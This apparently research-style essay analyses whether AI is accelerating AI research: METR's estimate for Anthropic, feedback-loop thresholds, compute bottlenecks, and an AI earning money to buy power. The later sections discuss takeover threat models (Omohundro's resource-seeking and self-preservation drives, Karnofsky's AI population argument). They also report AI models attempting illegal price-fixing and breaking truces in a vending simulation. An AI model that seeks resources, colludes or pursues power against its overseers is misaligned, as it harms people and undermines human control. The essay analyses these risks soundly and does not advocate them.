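METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but calls that figure substantially uncertain. If progress is now 1.9 times the old rate, as estimated, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and progress without it would be about 1.2 times the old rate. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but thinks other factors probably helped it begin in late 2025. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers described "signs of life".

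Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is one of METR's most important conclusions and one of the hardest for outsiders to assess.

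The estimate also covers only well-specified tasks with clear answers that a benchmark can score. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) omitted that limit when it described Anthropic as "developing its artificial intelligence systems" about twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR itself considers the link to broader real-world ability uncertain, and scores on many of the benchmarks are already close to the maximum.

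Salvaggio is suspicious of the exercise. He points to METR's close ties with the industry and to the timing, about two weeks before Anthropic was due to go public at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. He also describes the report as commissioned by Anthropic. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, and it disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from the company.

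Anthropic's public statements don't fit easily with a simple story of hype. Its public risk report in August described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version gave a less certain estimate and described a figure above 2 as plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling caused by AI as a warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed this early warning threshold.

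The result also surprised people who follow the field closely. In August 2025, METR had asked experts and skilled forecasters how likely effective compute was to grow three times as fast by 2029. The experts' median answer was 20% and the forecasters' was 8%. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) adds that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

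### A faster pace is not a rising pace

Suppose a company's models used to gain 10 index points a year and then gain 20 in one year. We can't tell from that year alone whether the pace has doubled once or will keep doubling every year. The models would gain 20 points in each of the next two years in the first case, but 40 and then 80 in the second.

A feedback loop can produce either pattern. Suppose that every unit of progress makes AI a good enough researcher to bring about half a unit more. That half brings a quarter, the quarter an eighth, and so on. With the original unit, the total comes to 2, so progress ends up twice as fast as it would be without feedback, and it stays there. If we call the strength of the loop G, which is one half in this case, the pace settles at:

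1 ÷ (1 − G)

times its old level, provided that staff and compute keep growing as they did before. When G reaches 1, the sum has no limit and the pace keeps rising. Self-sustaining acceleration therefore needs a loop about twice as strong as the one needed to double the pace.

METR's estimate of 1.9 would require a G of only 0.47 if AI caused all the acceleration, or 0.42 if AI caused 80% of it. Both figures assume that the pace has already settled, which may well be false after only a year. If it is still rising, a stronger loop could have produced the same 1.9.

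Someone looking only at released models could argue that there was a single jump, when Mythos appeared, and no lasting change in the rate. Mowshowitz thinks the unreleased models rule this out. Including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made the line look steeper throughout. But a steeper line does not by itself show self-sustaining acceleration, which would make the line curve upwards even if Anthropic stopped hiring and adding compute.

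### The 15% threshold

Two months before METR published its assessment, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimated the strength of the loop from its parts by multiplying three numbers.

The first is the returns to research, which must exceed 1 for a fully automated loop to accelerate in the standard model. Algorithmic efficiency has been tripling each year, and so have the research workforce and the stock of chips. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of the inputs gives ln 3 ÷ ln 3, or 1.

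Next comes the effect of efficiency on capability. Across past models, each tripling of effective compute went with a rise of about 7 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, or 6.5 points for each unit of its natural logarithm. The last number is the increase in research productivity from one more index point, x. Putting them together gives:

G = 1 × 6.5 × x

G exceeds 1 if x is above 1/6.5, or about 15%. Gaining one point through better algorithms takes about 15% more efficiency, and with returns of 1, that makes the next improvement about 15% harder to find. To compensate, the better model has to raise research productivity by at least as much. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

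Cunningham and colleagues had almost no direct evidence about x, so they estimated it roughly. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff later reported the fourfold gain, and Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, because 1.09 to the 16th power is roughly 4. That makes G about 0.6, below the threshold.

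With a G of 0.6, the pace would settle at 2.5 times its old level. This is within METR's range, though the agreement may be partly luck, because several inputs could easily be wrong.

The fourfold gain is probably too high, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge. It also describes tasks that people do, and labour is only one input to research. If total research productivity has only doubled, x falls to a little over 4%.

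But 9% is an average over the whole period, and the gain per point has probably been rising. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 did far more for researchers than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If x had risen steadily from zero to its present level, an average of 9% would mean a latest value of about 17%, just above the 15% threshold. Nobody has shown that x rose this way, but the example shows that an average of 9% does not rule out a current value above the threshold.

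The 15% threshold is no more certain. It depends heavily on how fast algorithmic efficiency has been improving, and Cunningham and colleagues list very different estimates of that rate. If their other inputs stayed the same, the threshold would change as follows.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Returns to research | Productivity gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5× (initial training, small models) | 0.4 | 42% |
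| 2.5× (initial training, frontier models) | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3× (the figure they use) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5× (all stages of training) | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10× (all stages, a 2026 estimate) | 2.1 | 7% |

At a tenfold yearly gain, the rough estimate of 9% would already be enough for self-sustaining acceleration. But research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold a year. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If efficiency gains have not sped up to match, the returns are lower and the threshold is higher.

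Other researchers have used the history of software to estimate the returns. In 2025 Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, writing for the research organisation Forethought, argued that feedback from automated AI research could plausibly overcome diminishing returns. Davidson and Thomas Houlden then modelled such an explosion with a central value of about 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. The central value would lower the threshold to 13%, while a value of 0.4 would put it at 38% and a value of 3.6 at 4%. The definitions don't match exactly, since Eth and Davidson focused mainly on research labour and Cunningham and colleagues also count compute for experiments. Even so, the range is wide enough to include both a loop that runs away and one that quickly dies out.

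In a note for METR, Cunningham and Parker Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and "a first draft". They don't find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Why Naam finds a much larger gap

If the loop needs 15% and has 9%, it has to become about 1.7 times stronger. But the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, "let alone run away".

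He illustrates this with the model by Cunningham and colleagues, so the disagreement seems to be about the model's inputs. If the threshold is 15% and the actual gain is 5 to 10 times smaller, each index point adds only 1.5% to 3% to research productivity. Over the same 16 points, research would have become 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive, rather than four times. That is close to what METR's survey of technical workers found, and a reader who distrusts Anthropic's staff survey could reasonably prefer this lower estimate. Cunningham and colleagues used the fourfold figure because they lacked more direct evidence, and they note that even a gain that large would leave the loop below the threshold.

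If G is 0.1 to 0.2, as Naam estimates, feedback would eventually make progress 1.1 to 1.25 times as fast. METR's central estimate is well above that, even after allowing for other causes. Naam wrote in September, before METR published data from the unreleased models, and titled one section "We're Not Seeing Signs of Acceleration". His estimate could still be right if the true speed-up is near the bottom of METR's range, or if AI caused much less of it than METR thinks. But on the present evidence, a gap of about two looks more likely than a gap of ten.

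Naam expects AI to progress extremely fast compared with nearly any other technology, and he says he could be underestimating it, as many forecasters have before him.

### What superintelligence within a year would require

Ajeya Cotra draws the opposite conclusion from METR's result. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), she argues that if the acceleration compounds, a "naive extrapolation" leads to superintelligence within a year.

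Cotra first estimates how much AI must already be helping researchers. Growth in training compute has not sped up, so better methods must account for the whole acceleration. If methods used to supply half of all progress, they must now improve three times as fast for overall progress to be twice as fast. She allows for methods improving 2 to 3 times as fast as before.

Research also needs compute for experiments, which AI labour can only partly replace. Cotra assumes that labour and compute matter equally, so a given gain in methods requires the square of that gain in labour, or 4 to 9 times. She raises this to about 10 because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times from their internal models. Cotra compares a tenfold gain to giving a researcher ten days for every day that passes outside, which is much more useful than having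 ten researchers who must coordinate.

The claimed tenfold gain in labour does not by itself put the loop above the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. If labour and compute matter equally, it makes research only about 3.2 times as productive. Anthropic's internal models are more than 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the average gain in research productivity is at most 7% per point. With returns of 1, that is less than half the threshold.

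Cotra's extrapolation therefore depends on the next few points being worth much more than the average one, which they might be. Anthropic's staff reported a gain of about 4 times in April and about 12 times in the autumn. Taken at face value, this rise would clear the 15% threshold if models gained no more than seven points in between, or no more than three or four if labour is only half of research. These are informal answers to different surveys, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

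Several other conditions also have to hold. METR's central estimate has to be roughly correct, and AI has to be the main cause. A shortage of compute for experiments must not hold back the research as labour becomes abundant. Anthropic has to be able to train several generations of models within the year. Ord shows that how long each round takes is decisive, although Cotra's argument requires only a very fast loop, not a mathematical singularity.

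Finally, for AI to run away, higher benchmark scores must also bring the broad abilities that superintelligence requires. METR's results don't establish that they do, because METR measured progress only on tasks with clear answers.

### Can AI judge which research is worth doing?

Mowshowitz cites another extrapolation, by the writer Benjamin Todd, in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and nearly all of that research is plausibly automated by the end of that year. Leading research requires choosing what to work on, and the evidence that AI can do this is mixed.

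Anthropic compared its researchers' decisions during AI research with Claude's. Cunningham and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview made the better decision 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for models from 2025. AI also tends to beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but it does poorly on complex debugging.

Studies from outside the company have had mixed results. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Chenglei Si and colleagues (2025) found that language models' ideas for AI research were rated highly compared with people's ideas. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Dhruv Trehan and Paras Chopra, 2026) draws on four attempts at autonomous research and reports a range of weaknesses, both in the taste needed to choose good ideas and in carrying them out. Cunningham and colleagues, who cite both studies, add that nobody yet has a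 clear way to describe where AI falls short of human researchers.

A high rating for an idea does not show that the research would succeed, and four attempts are a small sample. Choosing a project may also be harder than choosing the next step within one. An AI midway through a project can use its code and results to decide what to try next. To pick a new project, it has to predict whether untried work will be worthwhile, and it usually gets no quick feedback on that prediction.

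Cunningham and colleagues describe what could happen if AI's judgement lags behind its other research skills. AI would rapidly improve the parts of model development where a computer can check the answer, causing a burst of faster progress. But such gains can run out quickly. For example, if the low-level code that runs a chip already achieves 50% of the possible speed, AI labour can at most double it. Progress would then depend on finding new model designs and better ways of learning, where ideas are expensive to test and choosing the right one matters most.

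## Would a shortage of compute for experiments stop the loop?

Testing a new model design takes a lot of compute because nobody can tell from a description whether it will work. Someone has to train a model with the new design and compare it with a model that uses the old one. A company can make many copies of an AI researcher, but all the copies have to share the same chips for their experiments. The objection is that beyond some point, adding researchers would only make the wait for chips longer.

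If AI reached expert level, OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. GovAI estimates that OpenAI can generate about ten trillion tokens a day, and on a benchmark of AI research tasks, models used an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. The 20 million figure assumes that expert-level AI would use a similar number of tokens.

Experiments already use a great deal of compute. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and that only about a tenth went on the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data and other research.

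### How well can labour replace compute?

Economists often describe how two inputs combine with a constant-elasticity production function. If L is research labour and E is compute for experiments, and the two matter equally at the start, effective research effort R is:

R = [½E^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The parameter ρ (rho) determines the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − ρ), which measures how far a company changes its mix of inputs when their relative prices change. If researchers become twice as expensive relative to compute, a company with an elasticity of 2 uses four times as much compute per researcher, so it spends a smaller share of its budget on labour. With an elasticity of 0.5, it uses only 1.4 times as much, so labour takes a larger share.

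Two inputs are substitutes if their elasticity of substitution is above one, and complements if it is below one. At zero, adding only one input doesn't increase output, just as extra drivers can't deliver more goods without extra lorries.

Now suppose that labour rises a thousandfold while compute stays at 1. With an elasticity of 2, ρ is ½ and:

R = (½ + ½√1000)² = 266

With an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1 and:

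R = 1 ÷ (½ + ½ × 1/1000) = 1.998

A thousand times as many researchers achieve 266 times as much in one case and barely twice as much in the other.

| Elasticity | Labour ×2 | Labour ×1,000 | Labour ×1,000,000 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.46 | 266 | 250,000 | none |
| 1 | 1.41 | 32 | 1,000 | none |
| 0.83 | 1.40 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 0.71 | 1.38 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

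The elasticity also changes the condition for a runaway. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) shows that if the elasticity is above 1, the loop accelerates when the returns to research exceed 1, as in the standard model. If the elasticity is below 1, the loop can accelerate only if ideas get easier to find over time. But if ideas did get easier to find, a fixed staff of humans could set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

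An elasticity of exactly one puts no ceiling on progress, but it still makes an explosion harder, because only labour's share of the returns counts. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimate that AI companies spend about two-thirds of their research money on compute, which leaves a third for labour. Their central estimates of the returns to research in three fields of AI run from 1.2 to 1.9. A third of that is 0.4 to 0.6, which is below one, so the loop fizzles out.

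### Four companies and two answers

Whitfill and Wu also tried to measure the elasticity. They collected figures from 2014 to 2024 for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, and compared the compute each company used per employee with the price of labour relative to compute. They estimated the elasticity at 2.58, which would make labour a good substitute for compute.

To learn whether an idea works in the largest models, researchers may need experiments of nearly that size, which cost more as the models grow. So in a second version, Whitfill and Wu replaced compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run. They estimated an elasticity of −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, as in the case of the lorries and drivers.

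Both answers come from the same history, in which companies spent a growing share of their research money on compute. A unit of compute was getting cheaper relative to wages, so the growing share implies that companies were using compute to replace labor. But the largest training runs grew so fast that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. (If compute halves in price while the largest run grows tenfold, an experiment at 1% of that size costs five times as much.) If the price that matters is the price of an experiment, the growing share suggests that companies couldn't do without compute.

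Both numbers rest on only 27 observations, each for one company in one year. The headcounts don't separate researchers from other staff, and many of the wages come from job adverts and sites such as Glassdoor. The weakest figure is compute for research. Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of the compute for training, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Denain and Wu's estimate for the same company and year implies that research used about nine times as much compute as training, a ratio nearly thirty times higher, though research and training may be defined differently in the two estimates.

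Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the near-frontier estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed much over the decade. A wrong but constant ratio would do no harm. They don't choose between their two versions. The simpler one has better data, but if it were correct, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the result. In the study behind the 15% threshold, which they later worked on with Cunningham, they call their earlier findings inconclusive.

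### Could AI researchers manage with cheaper experiments?

Tom Davidson had already given many replies to the objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), several of them about evidence from other industries. One estimate for American manufacturing puts the elasticity between labour and capital at 0.7, which would limit the speed-up from unlimited AI researchers to about sixfold. The economic estimates Davidson had heard of imply limits from twofold to 100-fold.

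Davidson doubts that these estimates apply to AI research. They often come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold. Most cover periods too short for firms to reorganise, and they describe extra workers, not cleverer or faster ones. These are good reasons to distrust the estimates, but they don't provide a better one. After discussing with AI researchers what they could do with abundant labour, Davidson finds a limit below tenfold implausible, and he guesses that the elasticity lies between 0.83 and 1. In the table, the results for the two ends of that range differ by only a factor of three when labour rises a thousandfold, but by a factor of about 40 when it rises a millionfold.

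Better judgement would get more out of each experiment. AI researchers could come up with better ideas, design tests more carefully and stop failing runs early. If one experiment in ten now leads to an improvement, perfect judgement could make the same compute up to ten times as productive. But that gain could happen only once, and later improvements would still take more and more experiments as the easy ideas ran out.

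Better algorithms could also let a company run more experiments on the same chips. When efficiency doubles, the company can train twice as many test models of a given ability, so Davidson argues that the number of experiments isn't fixed. However, the company will use the better algorithms in its largest models too. Suppose it can run 100 tests a year, each using 1% of the compute of its largest training run. After efficiency doubles, it can run 200 tests at the old level of ability, but each will use only 0.5% of the compute of the largest run. The extra tests help only if results from these smaller models still apply to the largest ones.

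Most of the dispute is therefore about whether small experiments are good enough. Davidson argues that they are, because algorithms have kept improving even though the world can now run fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago. The number fell because the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute. This is a fair objection to the view that progress requires a fixed number of near-frontier experiments. But total compute and research staff both grew rapidly over those ten years, and compute would not grow rapidly in a loop driven by software alone. GovAI warns that estimates of software progress from this period may include gains that only growing compute made possible.

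In a LessWrong discussion of *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson accepted a related historical argument, that the ratio of labour to compute has already changed by orders of magnitude without either becoming a hard bottleneck. He added that this argument is less persuasive if the scarce input is near-frontier experiments.

Direct tests of how much small experiments can reveal give mixed results. Henry Josephson of the University of Chicago's XLab reports, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, that the algorithms that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and validate. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, also found that many gains depend on scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains in large training runs but fairly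 small gains in small ones, so a researcher with little compute could easily have underrated it. Gundlach and colleagues' own experiments were small, though, and they could not rule out that better settings would change their results.

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue in *Small-Scale Experiments* that small models seem uninformative about larger ones mainly because researchers don't tune their settings enough. When they tried only four combinations of settings at each size, they could see no regular relationship between size and performance. With 256 combinations, they could accurately predict the performance of a model eight times larger than any used to make the prediction.

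Lourie and colleagues then revisited where to put the layers that keep the numbers inside a transformer stable, a question that had taken the field nearly three years to settle. They reached the accepted answer using models of at most 134 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), with as much compute as a handful of billion-parameter training runs.

This is the best evidence for Davidson's view, but it has limits. Lourie and colleagues already knew the accepted answer. When they extended their curves far beyond the sizes they had tested, one way of fitting them favoured the other design. Small errors in a curve grow the further it is extended, and frontier models are far more than eight times larger than the models in this study. The method also doesn't cover changes to training data, which may account for much of the progress in AI.

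Davidson's last reply is that AI needs only one way to improve that avoids the bottleneck, such as better software around an existing model. Ord's doubt about repeatedly rewriting that software applies here. Davidson put the chance of an explosion despite compute bottlenecks at 10% to 40%. He defined an explosion as effective training compute rising at least 100,000-fold within a year, with no new hardware.

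### Many weak researchers and one outstanding one

The production function treats labour as a single quantity, so enough poor researchers can always replace a good one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, thinks this is wrong for AI research, because it implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better work than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

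Tadepalli, of GovAI, divides research into tasks instead. Capability is the share of those tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is the amount of work that a unit of compute yields on the tasks AI can do, counting the compute used to run AI but not to train it.

If AI becomes more efficient but no more capable, it still has to wait for people to do the tasks it can't do. If it can do nine-tenths of all tasks, and doing more of one task can't make up for doing less of another, the speed-up is at most tenfold, as in Thorstad's example. With the moderate substitution between tasks that Tadepalli assumes, an elasticity of 0.61, the limit is about 370-fold. Running more copies of the AI can't raise either limit, but making it able to do more of the tasks can.

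Greater capability isn't enough either. If AI can do more tasks but needs as much compute for each one, a fixed stock of chips must be split among more tasks, so less of each gets done. Self-sustaining acceleration therefore needs both capability and efficiency to improve fast enough, and extra progress in one can't make up for too little in the other.

Tadepalli estimates capability using METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete with a 50% success rate. Length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. From the distribution of task lengths in METR's tests, he calculates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that still needs people. He attributes slightly under half of the horizon's growth to software and the rest to compute.

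Both kinds of progress need returns above 1. Tadepalli's central estimates are 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). Both exceed 1 in 49% of his simulations, but he warns against reading that figure as the probability of an explosion. Efficiency has the lower return in 80% of the simulations, which makes the cost of running AI the more likely obstacle.

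The capability estimate is probably the less reliable of the two, despite its comfortable margin. It relies on the assumption that a task's difficulty for an AI depends only on how long the task takes a person. Choosing a research direction might take a person an afternoon and still be too hard for an AI that can complete software tasks that take a person a week.

Tadepalli's model also leaves out compute for experiments, as he acknowledges, so his 49% applies only if experiments don't hold research back. Efficiency gains may also depend on scale. By his account, Gundlach and colleagues found that training efficiency rose 6,930-fold between 2012 and 2023, and that all but a factor of 2.6 came from changes that depend on scale. If only that 2.6 counted, the returns would be about 0.1. That figure is too low, because new methods could still bring gains at today's scale, but the estimate may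 still depend heavily on growing compute.

### An experiment that could settle it

Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, and Ho and Whitfill propose something similar. The amounts would have to differ greatly between teams. The table shows that doubling labour raises output by 33% to 46% whatever the elasticity, and no realistic trial could reliably tell a 33% gain from a 46% gain. A team with a hundred times the labour and the same compute for experiments would achieve 30 times as much if the elasticity is 2, 10 times as much if it is 1, and only twice as much if it is 0.5.

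In a trial, a company could give one team a hundred times as much AI labour as another, though nobody could hire a hundred times as many people. The teams would need time to reorganise their work around it. Someone would then have to check that their improvements also work in a frontier-sized model, because otherwise the trial would measure only how good AI is at improving small models. Few organisations have enough compute for this check. Cunningham and colleagues also propose a much cheaper option, which is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

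Companies' budgets offer another clue, because as AI labour gets cheaper, spending should shift towards experiments if the two are complements and towards AI labour if they are substitutes. OpenAI reports that the share of its research compute used to run coding models grew 100-fold in six months, which suggests they are substitutes. But that share must have started at 1% or less, and the models also became able to do new kinds of work during those months, which would have raised spending on them in either case.

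## Could an AI earn money and buy its way to greater power?

An AI with an income could in principle buy more compute, as a company does when it runs short. This economic reinvestment loop is the second route to a godlike AI. The AI would sell its work or trade on financial markets, then spend the proceeds on running more copies of itself or a better model. The loop would keep growing even if algorithmic efficiency never improved again, as long as each dollar spent on compute earned more than a dollar.

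### Why an AI would want money

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro gave the standard reason for expecting an AI to seek resources, even if nobody built it to get rich. *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (Omohundro, 2007) lists resource acquisition as one of four "natural drives" of self-improving systems, alongside efficiency, self-preservation and creativity. *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) defines a drive as a tendency that any sufficiently advanced AI will have unless someone explicitly counteracts it.

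The argument works because resources help with nearly every goal. An AI that wants to cure a disease can pay for more experiments if it has more money, and one that wants to prove theorems can search for longer if it has more compute. Developers could therefore give AIs very different goals and find that they all want money and compute.

One exception, mentioned in the LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives*, is an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible. But even an AI with a goal that is easy to finish, such as making exactly one million paperclips, might spend more and more resources on checking its count, because it can never be completely certain that it counted correctly. The economist Joshua Gans repeats this argument of Bostrom's in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2018).

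In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares call such arguments intuitively compelling but primarily philosophical, and try to formalize them mathematically. The reinvestment loop doesn't depend on whether that attempt succeeds, because an AI's owner usually wants money even if the AI doesn't.

### Karnofsky's several hundred million workers

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argued that AIs of roughly human ability could rival humanity through numbers and wealth alone. He imagined an AI that can do anything a person can while working remotely from a computer. Training an AI takes far more compute than running it, so whoever trains the first such AI will already have enough compute to run a huge number of copies.

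Karnofsky assumed that training would take 10^30 operations and that each copy would need 10^14 operations per second to run. The compute for training could then run a single copy for:

10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years

It could equally run about 300 million copies for a year each. That is more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, including reserves, and about 6% of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky thought the copies could then earn money and buy or rent more hardware, which could quickly raise their number to billions. Their "virtual economy" might end up at least as big as the human one.

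The number of copies depends entirely on the ratio of the compute used for training to the compute needed to run each copy. If each copy needed ten times as much compute, there would be 30 million of them, which is close to GovAI's figure of about 20 million researchers at OpenAI. GovAI's figure doesn't depend on a forecast of training compute.

A large number of AIs would not necessarily become wealthy. Karnofsky expected that each AI might have the skills of an unusually well-paid person, such as a software engineer or a trader, and could earn a lot by human standards. But those people earn so much partly because there are few of them. If 300 million new engineers and traders started work in the same year, their pay would fall, and they would compete mainly with one another.

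### A worker that costs $2 an hour and earns $3

Some invented figures show how much depends on price. Suppose an AI worker costs $2 an hour to run on rented compute and earns $3 an hour. The AI pays for its compute at the start of each month, collects its earnings at the end, and spends everything on more copies. The number of copies then grows by 50% a month. One copy becomes about 130 after a year, 17,000 after two and 2.2 million after three.

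Well before that, the AI would run into a limit on demand or supply. Customers have only so much work that is worth $3 an hour to them, and the companies that rent out compute have only so many chips. As the AI expands, it has to lower its price to find more customers and pay higher rents to get more chips.

Growth is far slower if the AI has to buy its hardware. Suppose each copy needs a $30,000 machine and makes a profit of $1 an hour after paying $2 an hour for electricity and other running costs. A machine that works every hour of the year earns $8,760, a return of 29%. But if the machine lasts five years, the AI has to set aside $6,000 a year to replace it. That leaves $2,760, or about 9%, and at that rate the number of machines takes about eight years to double.

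The return also disappears quickly when prices fall.

| Price per hour of work | Copies after a year, if renting | Yearly return after depreciation, if buying |
|---|---|---|
| $3.00 | 130 | 9% |
| $2.68 | 34 | 0% |
| $2.50 | 15 | −5% |
| $2.10 | 1.8 | −17% |

The two columns describe alternative situations, since the rent for a machine would normally be well above its owner's running costs. Buying a machine becomes pointless if the price of work falls by about a tenth. It is also pointless if there are too few customers, because a machine that sits idle half the time earns $4,380 a year and loses $6,000 in value.

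Competition makes such a fall likely. If anyone can rent the same model and chips, one seller will offer the work for $2.90, another for $2.80, and the price will gradually fall towards the cost of running the AI. Customers and the owners of scarce chips would then receive most of the benefit.

In a simulation by Andon Labs, which tests AI systems by having them run businesses, three models ran competing vending machines and could email one another. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* adds that Claude Opus 5 broke 11 truces. The models attempted price-fixing, which is generally illegal, but failed to keep prices up for long.

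An AI that earns the same return as everyone else will never own a larger share of the world's capital. Suppose it starts with a millionth of that capital, and everyone else's capital grows by 5% a year. If the AI's capital grows by 20% a year, it will take about 103 years to own as much as everyone else combined. At 50% a year, it will take about 39 years. The AI therefore needs an advantage that lasts for decades and still works when it owns much of the world's capital, such as a much better model that nobody can copy. A clever trading strategy wouldn't be enough, since most strategies stop working when too much money follows them.

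### What AI agents have earned in simulations and offices

AI agents make money fairly reliably in simulations. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year. It searches for suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and handles refunds, while some suppliers try to cheat it. GPT-6 Astra, an earlier version of OpenAI's current flagship model, finished with an average of $15,515 over five runs, and Claude Opus 5 with $11,182.

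Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page reports Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could make roughly $63,000, about four times the best AI score. The top AI score has risen by about $822 a month. At that rate, AI would match the human estimate in almost five years, though linear extrapolation is a crude way to predict AI progress.

Turning $500 into $15,515 on the benchmark shows that an AI can stay competent through a long job, which the reinvestment loop requires. It doesn't show that the AI's business would keep growing. The agent has one machine on one street, so its income can't grow beyond what passers-by will spend there, and it can't use its profits to buy compute.

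The same task was much harder with real customers. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7 lost money running a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. It did not take up a customer's offer of $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. It gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount, although they made up nearly all of its customers. When someone pointed this out, it announced an end to discount codes but brought them back within days.

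Results improved in the next phase, which used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that loss-making weeks largely disappeared as the business expanded to New York and London. Anthropic gave the agent better tools and forced it to check prices and delivery times before quoting them. People still approved every purchase, stocked the shelves and rescued the agent from bad deals, including an onion contract that would have broken a 1958 American law.

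The amounts were also small. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) puts total sales from seven real vending machines at just over $14,000, before costs.

An AI could also earn money by freelancing, which doesn't require it to think up a business. The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI launched in October 2025, tests this with 240 projects that human freelancers had already completed. The best agent at the time did acceptable work on 2.5% of them. Current models are much stronger, so that figure is best read as a baseline.

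### What happened when agents started companies

Several tests in 2026 came closer to the reinvestment loop, because agents had real money and had to find their own customers. Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* describes an agent that received an existing iPhone app, $350 and 24 hours. The agent gained five users, earned no revenue and lost $447. The loss was more than it started with, presumably because the figure includes the cost of running the model.

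The company then gave each of seven leading models $300 and a computer for 72 hours, and told them to make as much money as possible. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) reports that they again earned nothing. They spent $360 on purchases and about $2,800 on inference, the compute needed to run them. Almost every agent chose to sleep for most of the time, and one slept for over 40 hours straight. These systems evidently did not have a strong drive to acquire resources, though Omohundro's argument for such a drive was about far more advanced ones.

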